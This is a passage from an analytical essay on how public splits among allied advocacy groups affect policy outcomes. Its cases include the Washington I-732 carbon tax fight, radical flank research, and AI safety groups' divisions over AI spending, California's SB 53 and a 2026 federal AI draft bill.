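The restriction doesn't completely separate Anthropic's money from the campaign, because if Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, with no such limit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

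Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent more than $21 million of that for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future, the industry's network, opposed him, while Public First, which supports AI safeguards, backed him with about $15 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Supporters of AI safeguards therefore spent their largest sum on any race trying to help one sympathetic candidate beat another, and the industry's side paid to defeat Bores but got a winner with similar views.

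AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. Cryptocurrency committees spent about $170 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

Some critics see little difference between the two AI networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given to political groups by AI companies, executives and investors, and treats OpenAI and Anthropic as parts of one small industry buying influence. The Center campaigns for limits on political spending, so it has reason to object to both. An AI safety group that shared its view would avoid a coalition that takes Anthropic's money, even if the group and the coalition agreed on every clause of a bill.

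The sums, the donors and the restrictions on Anthropic's gifts are documented. Showing that its money changed a safety group's position on a bill would take more evidence, such as a reversal soon after a grant, or a pattern in which groups with the same donor kept taking the same side while similar groups without that donor did not. Outsiders will struggle to make that comparison because nonprofits like Public First Action do not have to publish the names of their donors. Anthropic announced its own gifts, but about three-quarters of what Public First Action had raised by the end of June came from other sources.

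## Does press coverage widen small disagreements?

Initiative 732, the carbon tax on Washington State's 2016 ballot, drew national attention in the last weeks of the campaign largely because environmentalists disagreed about it. Reporters have a reason to look for the dissenting ally, since an environmental group's refusal to back a climate measure is more newsworthy than unanimous support. Readers may then come to think that the allies are further apart than they are.

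Coverage could also turn an argument about how to spend tax revenue into one about what sort of people are on the other side. A group may find it harder to change a position it has taken in public, and opponents can quote one ally against another. The I-732 dispute is useful for checking these ideas because anyone can compare the groups' published positions with the articles.

### What the groups said and what the papers printed

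The Sierra Club's position on I-732 is the easiest to check, since the club chose "do not support" over both "neutral" and "oppose". Eos' *Carbon Tax Initiative Fails in Washington State* accurately reported that the club "declined to support" the measure. Associated Press' *Washington Voters to Decide on Nation's First Carbon Tax* (2016) said that major environmental groups "oppose the initiative" and gave the Sierra Club's criticisms as an example. The Seattle Spectator (2016), a student newspaper, wrote that the club was officially "taking a position against the measure". Harvey's *The bizarre fight over Washington's measure to tax carbon*, in the Washington Post, listed the state chapter among groups that had "spoken out against" I-732. That fairly described the chapter's criticism, but few readers would have guessed that the club had decided not to oppose the measure.

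The Christian Science Monitor printed a correction in October for blurring this distinction. Its November article, *Washington's carbon tax*, again said simply that "environmentalist" groups were opposing the initiative. Some were, such as Washington Conservation Voters, but the Sierra Club and Climate Solutions were not. Storrow's article and one by Vice News also carry corrections, but only to the name of the business association that led the "no" campaign.

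The looser wording spread to the discussion site MetaFilter, where Chrysostom (2016) began the thread *Initiative 732* with the opening of a Vox article, which said that most big environmental groups had "come out against" the tax.

The groups were partly responsible. The Washington Environmental Council had only declined to support I-732, but its president, Becky Kelley, told Vice News that most members of the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy thought it "terribly naive and fairly destructive". When the chair of the Sierra Club's state chapter explained the club's position in its newsletter, one member told Seattle Weekly that the article was "a scathing attack". A reporter who heard such language and wrote "oppose" got the formal position wrong but was close to the underlying opinion.

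The press used the language of combat. The Post's headline called the fight "bizarre", and Storrow wrote of an "environmental civil war". K.C. Golden, an adviser at Climate Solutions, complained to The Christian Science Monitor that "the media like to play up the skirmishes". But Storrow's article also clearly explained that the two sides disagreed about whether Republicans could be won over.

Press coverage may have made the dispute worse, but the dispute began before the big headlines. Cascadia Planet (2015) reports that Climate Solutions and the Washington Environmental Council sent out emails attacking the carbon-tax initiative in April 2015. Three months later, the Seattle Times ran "Carbon-tax initiative divides environmentalists" across its Sunday front page, according to Daily Kos' *Washington first state to price carbon by popular vote*.

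### From revenue to identity

Vice News wrote that the Alliance's refusal could look like "injured egos", and compared it to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. In the same article, Kelley said the groups were refusing because they expected the policy to fail, not because they felt excluded. But the Sierra Club's own statement began with the exclusion of communities of colour and low-income people. The Alliance had about 150 member groups, and no single motive would have applied to all of them.

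Some coverage presented the dispute as being about the movement's character. Grist's *Inside the Carbon Tax Fight That's Dividing Environmentalists* traced it to an effort by powerful green groups to move away from a largely white perspective. The endorsement board of The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, thought I-732's backers were the wrong people to be "telling the state what to do on climate policy". Changing the measure's text would not have met that objection.

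But participants said similar things themselves. Yoram Bauman, Carbon Washington's founder, told Storrow that the left used climate change "to turn out their base". The Carbon Tax Center, which favours carbon taxes, quoted a tweet from the news service Greenwire that described Koch Industries and the activist Van Jones as "united" against the measure. It then suggested its own version, in which the "Fossil-Fuel Right" had teamed up with the "Doctrinaire Left".

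In White and Langer's experiments, described earlier, people became cooler towards a similar group when researchers drew their attention to the mainstream. National coverage might also make activists cooler towards similar groups by reminding them that outsiders are watching. The I-732 record fits this idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people became angrier as the vote approached.

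Journalists who cover artificial intelligence have a similar pair of labels. "AI safety" usually means concern about catastrophes from advanced systems, and "AI ethics" means concern about present harms such as discrimination. These labels describe what people worry about most, which is a poor guide to the bills they would accept. In 2022, 48 civil rights and digital privacy groups signed one letter for the same privacy bill, although the two kinds of group had different main concerns. The experience of I-732 cannot show whether the AI labels have made the two sides less willing to cooperate. Counting the labels in news stories would not show this either, because many people apply them to themselves. A more informative test would compare news stories about a particular AI bill with the positions that groups filed on it, and check whether groups that had been close moved apart after the stories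 appeared.

### Going back on a public position

The best evidence that publicity makes it harder to back down comes from the Sierra Club. A national bylaws volunteer defended the refusal to let the state committee become neutral by citing the "several months of publicly discussing" its original stance.

Bernton's Seattle Times report, *You'd think the Sierra Club would back carbon-cutting I-732*, shows how hard it would have been to change the committee's position. Before the committee met, a national staff member ruled that a new vote would break the rules of order. On 25 August 2016, 17 of the committee's 18 members joined a conference call and agreed to appeal against the ruling. The chair then tried to adjourn and left the call. Eight members stayed on and voted, with one abstention, for a neutral position. A panel that included the same staff member later found the vote improper.

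Publicity was only one obstacle here, since the national office also had rules to enforce and disliked I-732 itself. Other groups did change their positions. Audubon Washington switched to supporting the measure after surveying its members. Daily Kos' *What is going on* reports that the climate group 350 Seattle went from endorsing I-732 to being neutral. The post's writer had to explain the change to a puzzled woman at one of the group's meetings, so it did cause some confusion. A survey like Audubon's probably makes a reversal easier, because leaders can say that their members asked for it.

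### What opponents did with the split

According to Harvey, the fossil fuel industry put money into the "no" campaign late, with $250,000 from American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers at the end of October and $50,000 from Koch Industries days before the vote. Rebuild the Dream, an economic justice organisation that Van Jones founded, ran its own Facebook advertisements against I-732 at a reported cost of $10,000. Greenwire used the word "united" for two separate efforts of very different size, made for opposite reasons. The industry donors may have seen the split as an opportunity or noticed that the polls were close.

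More direct evidence comes from 2018, when the state voted on Initiative 1631, the carbon fee that the Alliance had written. Three weeks before the vote, a BP communications director sent colleagues a digest of press clippings, which a House committee later obtained (Wolf (2018), *Washington NO on 1631*). The first item was a post by the Seattle weather blogger Cliff Mass urging people who worry about the climate to vote "no". The digest also included editorials in favour of the fee, so it was partly ordinary press monitoring. It shows that BP noticed when a person worried about the climate opposed the measure, but not what BP did with that knowledge.

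The Everett Herald printed two opinion articles side by side. The president of a local Audubon society argued for the fee, and the president of a regional ironworkers' council argued against it. The ironworkers' president called cutting emissions "an admirable goal" but feared for his members' jobs. The head of the State Labor Council, however, was part of the coalition behind the fee. Printing one article on each side gives a dissenting union as much space as the whole coalition it disagrees with. Readers still learned, correctly, that unions did not all agree.

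### Did the coverage cost votes?

In a poll taken soon after I-732 lost, 67% of Washington voters wanted action on climate change, and almost 30% called the tax "too flawed" and wanted to wait for a better measure, according to Naked Capitalism's *Don't Call It a Tax* (2018). The Alliance's members had been saying nearly the same thing, so their message may have reached voters, through the news or directly. But the business campaign also attacked the measure's design, and some voters may have told interviewers "too flawed" because it sounded more respectable than "too expensive".

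Polls from before the vote differ too much to show the effect of a particular headline. Storrow cited one that had the measure ahead by 42% to 37%. The measure finished with 40.75%, so its support barely moved during the weeks of heaviest coverage. The undecided voters who chose "no" may have heard about the split, or they may just have been wary of a new tax. Harvey reported another poll that had the measure ahead by 51% to 44%, counting people who were leaning one way.

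Anderson and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of a campaign. The 20-point gap they found between Washington and other states in 2018 is based on 3,760 people's answers about I-1631 or an equivalent measure. But this "campaign effect" includes everything voters heard, so it doesn't isolate the effect of news about a split. It does show that support can fall a long way even when the main environmental groups agree, as they did in 2018, although some voters may have remembered the 2016 quarrel.

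To isolate the effect of a split, researchers could describe the same measure to two random groups of voters, tell one group that environmental organisations support it and the other that those organisations disagree about it, and compare the answers. If the effect were about three points, roughly I-1631's gain over I-732 in liberal precincts, they would need some 4,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than twice Anderson and colleagues' whole sample. If a smaller experiment found no difference, that would be weak evidence that a split has no effect.

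Research on protest gives some reason to expect an effect. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment to seem legitimate to officials and possible recruits, according to EBSCO's *Framing Theory*. News of a quarrel damages the display of unity. *Effects of Mass Media Framing of Protest Movements* (2022) reviewed 29 studies of how coverage of protest affects audiences, and described earlier research as inconsistent. Even a reliable average from those studies would be a weak guide to ballot measures, because voters' dislike of a demonstration is quite different from their reaction to news that the Sierra Club has doubts about a tax.

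### How the press covered the nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s suggests that press coverage can weaken a movement without dwelling on its internal disagreements. About three-quarters of Americans supported a verifiable freeze in 1982. Entman and Rojecki used the campaign as a case study of how the news media keep the public quiet, and even supportive, when government policy goes against a stable majority.

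A Northwestern University dissertation, *Arms control movements and the media*, compared news coverage of the freeze with coverage of the campaign to ban nuclear tests between 1957 and 1963. It examined how three presidential administrations made arms control policy and how the news presented each movement's messages and members. The space each movement got rose and fell with the administration's policy-making and with editorial policy. As a result, the dissertation argues, both movements got their issues onto the agenda but did not achieve their goals. Hardly anyone in the earlier period questioned the moral authority of ordinary citizens to take part in the debate, but by the 1980s the media were more likely to defer to experts, even though those experts had partisan interests. Television brought out the basic issues better than the elite newspapers because its reports were simpler. Rojecki's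 *Silencing the Opposition* (1999), which covers similar ground, argues that journalists and policymakers sidelined citizen protest.

Reporters' deference to experts could also have affected the balance between arms control professionals and pacifists, who both supported the freeze. A reporter who wanted an expert would have called the professionals, which gave pacifists reason to think that the press was choosing the movement's spokespeople. This is an inference from the dissertation's findings, and a comparison of two movements cannot show how public opinion or Congress would have responded to different coverage.

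### What allies lose by keeping quiet

Reporting can also reveal differences that leaders would rather hide. Bernton's account of the conference call relied on internal Sierra Club emails and meeting minutes. Without it, the chapter's 24,000 members would have known the official position but might not have learned that part of the committee had tried to change it. The disagreement was real, and the members had an interest in knowing about it.

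Public criticism can also improve a text, as it did when critics of the 2024 federal privacy bill asked for a way to delete data brokers' records and got one. Allies who see a draft early, through publication or a leak, can object while it is still easy to change. Its authors may respond that a leak hardens positions before they have finished negotiating. Both can happen with the same draft, and which matters more probably depends on whether the authors are still willing to change it.

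When Bauman's former critics proposed I-1631 in 2018, he had to decide whether to speak up. In Stand-Up Economist's *Seattle Times op-ed on I-1631 carbon fee*, a post on his website, he explained that he thought active opposition would go too far, but that he would have felt responsible if he had said nothing and the measure had then hurt poor households or raised emissions. So he and a colleague published their concerns in The Seattle Times and promised to stay out of the campaign's way. Carbon Washington still endorsed I-1631. The newspaper cut some of the op-ed's evidence and wrote the headline, which called the measure a "carbon tax" although its sponsors had carefully called it a fee.

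He had been influenced by a 2016 vote on expanding Seattle's light rail. Alan Durning, who ran the Sightline Institute, personally recommended a "no" vote, but took down his discussion of the issue because he thought it was getting too much attention. An activist could then write in a popular voter guide that the transport experts the activist most respected were "100%, in favor". Durning's silence avoided a public quarrel among environmentalists, but it left some voters wrongly believing there was agreement.

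## Do united coalitions win more often than divided ones?

A single failed bill can't show how much a split among allies hurt its chances, because nobody can know how it would have fared had they been united. Political scientists have instead compared many lobbying efforts, but the largest studies measured coalitions' size, wealth and variety and did not record whether allies had publicly split. They therefore provide only indirect evidence on whether united coalitions win more often.

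### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) aimed to study typical lobbying rather than famous fights. They picked lobbyists at random from disclosure reports, with busier organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked each one about the last federal issue they had worked on. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to how much Medicare pays clinical social workers. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

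They sorted the people active on each issue into "sides". A side was everyone who wanted the same outcome, including government officials, whether or not they worked together. Each of the 214 sides scored 2 if it got what it wanted, 1 if it got part of it and 0 if it got nothing.

Most campaigns for change failed, and policy was unchanged after four years on 58 of the 98 issues. Larger sides did slightly better, but the correlation between size and success was only about 0.1 (1 would be a perfect correlation), which could easily be chance. The president's position mattered far more. The estimated chance of any change within two years was 6% when the administration defended existing policy and 24% when it did not.

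A large side is not necessarily a united one, so it also helps to look at how often each camp split. Baumgartner and colleagues found 22 issues on which several sides wanted change and worked against one another, but only six with more than one side defending existing policy. This supports the idea that groups find it easier to block a bill together than to agree on one. But the counting method exaggerates the contrast. Groups that want to keep the law as it is usually count as one side because they want the same outcome, even if they dislike each other, whereas reformers can want many different laws.

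The researchers thought that rivalry among reformers made change less likely but could not explain most of the failures, since three-quarters of the issues had only one or two sides. The issue with the most sides, seven, was the regulation of online pharmacies, and Congress never acted on it. Another 17 issues had only one side, and most of those proposals also failed. The Pentagon, for example, did not get the money to upgrade its Chinook helicopters during the study, although nobody objected. Potential opponents often stay quiet because they don't expect a proposal to advance.

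Of the 108 sides seeking change that described their difficulties, only seven mentioned divisions among allies, while 30 mentioned the cost of the proposal. Lobbyists may prefer not to discuss such divisions with strangers. The study's statistical model combined divisions among allies with seven other obstacles, including cost and weak data. It found no clear link between these obstacles and failure, but this result cannot show that divisions themselves are harmless.

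### Coalitions of unlike groups

A coalition's membership seems to matter more than its size. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It measured success by whether a coalition got the policy it wanted, and diversity by the mix of interests in the coalition, such as business associations alongside charities. Diverse coalitions succeeded significantly more often than uniform ones on issues that many other advocates were lobbying on, but less often on issues that attracted little lobbying.

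Junk argues that policymakers worry about a backlash when an issue is crowded, so they value signs of broad support. Strong outside competition also gives dissimilar partners a reason to settle their differences. On quiet issues, policymakers care less about broad support, but the partners still have to spend time reaching agreement.

The federal privacy bills and Washington State's carbon measures were all crowded issues, so Junk's result suggests that a broad coalition would have helped. But the 122 coalitions in the sample had already formed and were lobbying. Allies who tried to agree on a position and gave up would not be included, so the sample is better evidence of the benefits of agreement than of the chances of reaching it.

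Groups with little money may have the most to gain from cooperating. In *Success through cooperation* (2019), Junk reports that a companion study found active cooperation especially helps advocates with few resources. Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) similarly argues that American groups representing poor people can make up for their lack of money by lobbying with varied partners. Its main evidence is how such groups worked with others before the 1996 welfare reform. Because Phinney examined one law rather than a sample of bills, the book can't show how often these alliances win. Advocates can also influence a law while losing the main argument. The 1996 law ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, which many advocates for the poor had defended.

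A much larger study also found that only some alliances work. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar tracked more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice in the United States. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, Dwidar concluded that reliably successful coalitions had members with different backgrounds and specialities, and were organised to help those members learn from one another and adapt.

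### Uniting behind a likely winner

Even if united coalitions won more often, unity might not be the reason, because groups may unite around proposals that were going to pass anyway. Suppose allied groups consider 100 bills, 50 of which are popular with legislators. Legislators pass 60% of the popular bills and 20% of the others, whatever the groups do. If the groups unite behind 40 of the popular bills and 20 of the unpopular ones, they will win 28 of their 60 united campaigns, or 47%. They will win only 12 of the 40 on which they divide, or 30%. The 17-point gap would come entirely from which bills the groups united behind.

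Groups have reasons to join coalitions they expect to win. An ally with doubts about a clause has more to gain from signing on to a bill that will probably become law, since it may then have a say in how officials carry it out. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its makeup as a sign that it will succeed.

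The bias can also make coalitions look less effective than they are, if groups join forces mainly when they expect to lose. Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) analysed about 3,000 interest groups in six European countries and at the European Union, and described coalitions as a fall-back for weaker and more vulnerable groups.

Public splits may also be more common on bills that are close to passing. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that opponents of a change often save their effort until it gains ground, and allies who dislike a clause may do the same. California's privacy agency, for example, voted to oppose the 2022 privacy bill only after a House committee had approved it. A simple count of wins could therefore make divided coalitions look more successful than united ones.

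A better study would estimate each bill's prospects before the groups announced their positions, for example from its sponsors and whether the committee chair supported it. It would then compare bills with similar prospects. Lobbyists would still know things about a bill's prospects that these measures miss.

### Can a radical group help a moderate one?

Some activists argue that division can help a movement because a moderate group looks more reasonable beside a radical one. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term *radical flank effect* for the way a more radical group raises or lowers support for moderate ones.

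Haines (1984) found that outside funding for moderate American civil rights organisations rose at the height of Black radical activity, which contradicted the popular view that the radicals had done more harm than good. His data covered seven major organisations, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's later book, Morgan (1990) explains that Haines counted money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government.

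But the civil rights movement was changing in many ways at once, and donors may have responded to the moderates' own marches and lawsuits. Causation may also have run the other way, since a group losing attention to a moderate rival may adopt radical tactics to stand out. A rise in donations also does not mean that Congress became more willing to pass a law.

Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers randomly choose who hears about the radicals. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran one experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people and another on climate with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose tactics and demands varied, then about a moderate group described the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil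 fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one.

When one group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. In the animal rights experiment, it rose from 5.01 to 5.25 out of 7. Both increases are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radical group lost support, but support for climate policy did not fall. The effect was similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

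Radical demands, by contrast, had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Most allies who disagree about a bill use similar tactics and differ only in what they ask for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, for instance, both write letters to Congress, so their dispute over preemption would probably not make either look more moderate to the public. The experiments did not include legislators, who may react differently because they pay closer attention to what each group wants.

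Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice. The groups were also invented, so nobody had an existing opinion of them.

A British survey tested the idea with real groups. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a climate group that uses civil disobedience, disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. A 2024 study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues used surveys of 1,415 people from before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review* (2026). The Fund finances disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in publicising the result.

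Ostarek and colleagues attributed the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. But the protests were national news, so the researchers had no comparison group that hadn't heard about them. The annual United Nations climate summit also opened that week and may have made people more favourable to environmental groups in general. The two surveys were only about two weeks apart, so they can't show whether the gain lasted.

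### When the effect turns negative

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, however, found no increase in support for a more moderate climate group after people read about protesters blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure. These readers also became less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax.

Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies by Nylund and colleagues of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics turned people against the activists but did not reduce support for the wider climate movement. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used fake newspaper articles about two real kinds of dispute. A radical group increased support for the moderates in a British dispute over sustainable university catering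 (485 people), but its only effect in an American dispute over fracking (455 people) was to reduce support for the radicals.

The audience's politics may explain some of these differences. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, examined 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. They used a language model to rate attitudes towards Fridays for Future, which organised authorised marches, and tested whether those attitudes changed after coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads.

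For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds that readers' comments were more favourable to Fridays for Future rose by 7% in left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% in right-leaning ones. Coverage of Fridays for Future lowered those odds by 10% on the left and raised them by 4% on the right. Coverage of Last Generation, the more radical group, therefore helped Fridays for Future among readers who already sympathised with the cause and hurt it among those who did not.

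The gains did not last. Over the longer term, comments in left-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future, by 14% for every hundred articles about the group but only 7% for every hundred about Last Generation. People who comment on news sites are more politically engaged than most readers, so the wider public may have reacted less strongly.

A moderate group that needs votes from the other party should probably worry most about the right-leaning result. Simpson and colleagues suggest that the effect could turn negative if opponents persuade the public that the moderates and radicals are one group, and stay positive if the moderates keep their distance. But doing so usually means criticising an ally in public, which could start the kind of quarrel the moderates hoped to avoid.

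### Different demands and opposing votes

The case for radical groups mostly applies when groups divide the labour by asking the same government for different things. Pacifists in the nuclear freeze campaign, for example, could keep asking for abolition because a freeze would not have prevented abolition. In a split, by contrast, one ally works to defeat another's bill.

In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 55 favour a reform, and ten of those follow a radical group. If the group calls the bill a weak first step but wants it to pass, all 55 can vote for it. If the group tells those ten to vote no and they do, the bill fails with 45 votes. To pass it, the moderates would then have to win over six of the reform's original opponents just by looking reasonable beside the radicals. Nothing in the experiments suggests that this effect is strong enough to win those votes reliably.

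Allies can criticise a bill without trying to defeat it, as Yoram Bauman did with Washington State's carbon fee in 2018. Such criticism might have little effect if legislators know the critics will support the bill in the end, so a radical group's influence depends partly on a believable threat to oppose it. Carrying out the threat splits the coalition, and the distrust can outlast the disputed clause, as it did in the 1998 tobacco fight.

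Olzak and Ryo, in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, found that the movement was more likely to get the policy it wanted when Black civil rights organisations used a wider range of tactics. A wider range of goals led to more protests. But variety increased with the number of organisations, their resources and the amount of protest, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the movement's general strength.

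### After the antiwar coalition broke up

Allies who fall out over one decision may stop working together on others. The two main coalitions against the Iraq war, United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER, held a large march together in September 2005 and ended their partnership that December. In *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, Heaney and Rojas (2008) studied the consequences of the split by surveying protesters and mapping the links between organisations.

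The break weakened the ties between the former partners, but organisations that had stayed out of the quarrel gained a chance to act as go-betweens, and the movement's existing links limited the damage. Protests led by different coalitions attracted people of similar backgrounds but different political views, commitment and affiliations. These findings concern turnout and cooperation, and don't show whether the break made Congress less likely to end the war.

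The anti-war movement could still mobilise large crowds in January 2007, when United for Peace and Justice organised a rally in Washington that Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement* places at the height of the campaign. It declined only after the Democrats won the White House. Heaney and Rojas surveyed more than 10,000 people at the largest protests between 2004 and 2010 and concluded that many Democrats stopped taking part after that win. United for Peace and Justice then collapsed, leaving smaller coalitions and more radical leaders. The movement fragmented after the Democrats left, so fragmentation can't have driven them away.

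## How did AI safety groups divide over federal legislation in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025 Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and in May the House passed a ten-year moratorium that AI safety groups found easy to oppose. It would have overridden every state law aimed at AI, sparing only general laws that also apply to it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would have replaced the overridden laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill.

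In the accept-or-refuse model, a deal like this is worth less than existing law, so both hopeful and doubtful groups refuse it. Its opponents also did not have to agree on what should replace it. Supporters of a federal block on state AI laws tried again with the annual defence bill, and Republican leaders dropped it there too, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported. The safety groups' differences began to matter only when Congress offered them something in exchange.

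### What California passed

California had meanwhile tried two bills that required no concessions from safety groups. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered *frontier AI*, the most capable general models and the few companies that build them. It would have required those companies to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down. The state attorney general could have sued companies that did not comply. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but did not endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and many people saw the veto as a way to protect OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*.

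A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower replacement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they test for and handle catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state, but it imposes no general duty to take care. Wiener drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned in the meantime from a group of experts, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

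The governor and one leading company came to support the bill, mostly because it had moved closer to their positions. Encode, a student-founded advocacy group, co-sponsored both bills and accepted much less the second time. The model would predict this, since SB 53 did not stop California from passing a stronger law later. New York and Illinois soon passed similar laws, and Illinois added independent audits.

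The weakness of the California approach is now also clear. Bullock points out that a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that covers the required headings but commits it to little. His example is xAI, whose framework gives only a cursory description of its precautions, although its founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could end humanity. California has no realistic way to demand more.

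### A federal law in exchange for a freeze

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. A discussion draft is a text shared for comment before it is introduced as a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. By Bullock's account, Trahan agreed to work with Obernolte after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks.

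The draft applied mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have had to publish safety frameworks and explain how they judged whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. Violations could have cost them $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have licensed independent auditors to check the companies' precautions. According to a question-and-answer document from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which had a budget of $15 million.

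In return, for three years, federal law would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use the models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that had become a leading defender of state AI laws, was running advertisements in Trahan's home state against the idea before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned the existing floor into a ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but did not think the draft justified its preemption clause. The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also opposed the clause, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). So did Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy.

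A few objections went well beyond the clause. Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal" and complained that it did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes or young people's mental health. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion.

Other people worried about catastrophic risk liked most of the draft. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a LessWrong post based on an AI-assisted reading of all 269 pages, judged it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far and expressed surprise that the forum had discussed it so little. Bullock thought it contained by far the best federal framework proposed so far, but still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

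Bullock favors a federal law because he thinks the federal government has more capacity to regulate AI than the states do. Illinois, for example, requires companies to hire auditors, but its law barely defines who counts as competent and gives no agency explicit power to fill in the details. The companies choose and pay the auditors, so auditors will compete to be the least demanding. CAISI could have written rules on conflicts of interest, set minimum standards and revoked licences. No state has comparable staff or experience, and Bullock thinks the federal government needs years of practice before it has to regulate something much more dangerous.

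Bullock also thought refusing was riskier than many critics assumed. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a new model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. The government improvised that order from powers Congress had written for other purposes, and Bullock expected more orders like it without a new law.

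This complicates the model's fallback, because existing law now had two parts. State legislation was getting stronger, which made refusing more attractive, but federal policy consisted of voluntary reviews and sudden orders. A group that worked mostly with state legislators would have seen the fallback as good, and one that worried mostly about national security would have seen it as poor.

### How much state law would the draft have overridden?

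Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Some commentators thought it would override little else, but Bullock disagreed. Many groups' opposition depended on how much else it would override.

No earlier federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no court has interpreted it. It is narrower than "relating to", the phrase in the SECURE Data Act that worried privacy groups, and broader than "expressly regulates", which would cover only laws that name the forbidden subject. Courts have often considered what a state law does in practice as well as what it names. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from regulating.

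The clause could also override a state law on chatbots. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law appears to regulate deployment, but if a company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that it regulates development. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) similarly argued that the line between development and deployment looks sensible but fails in practice because the core safety work happens before release. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly override a Texas law against building AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override several states' laws on children's chatbots.

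He cared even more about laws that did not exist yet. The freeze would have covered 2027, 2028 and 2029, when he expected the risks to become harder to deny and state legislators to become bolder. How much a three-year delay matters depends on when the danger comes. Delaying a stronger state law by three years loses 15% of its benefits if they would be spread evenly over twenty years, but 60% if they would be spread evenly over the next five. An expiry date is therefore much more reassuring to people who expect AI to change slowly.

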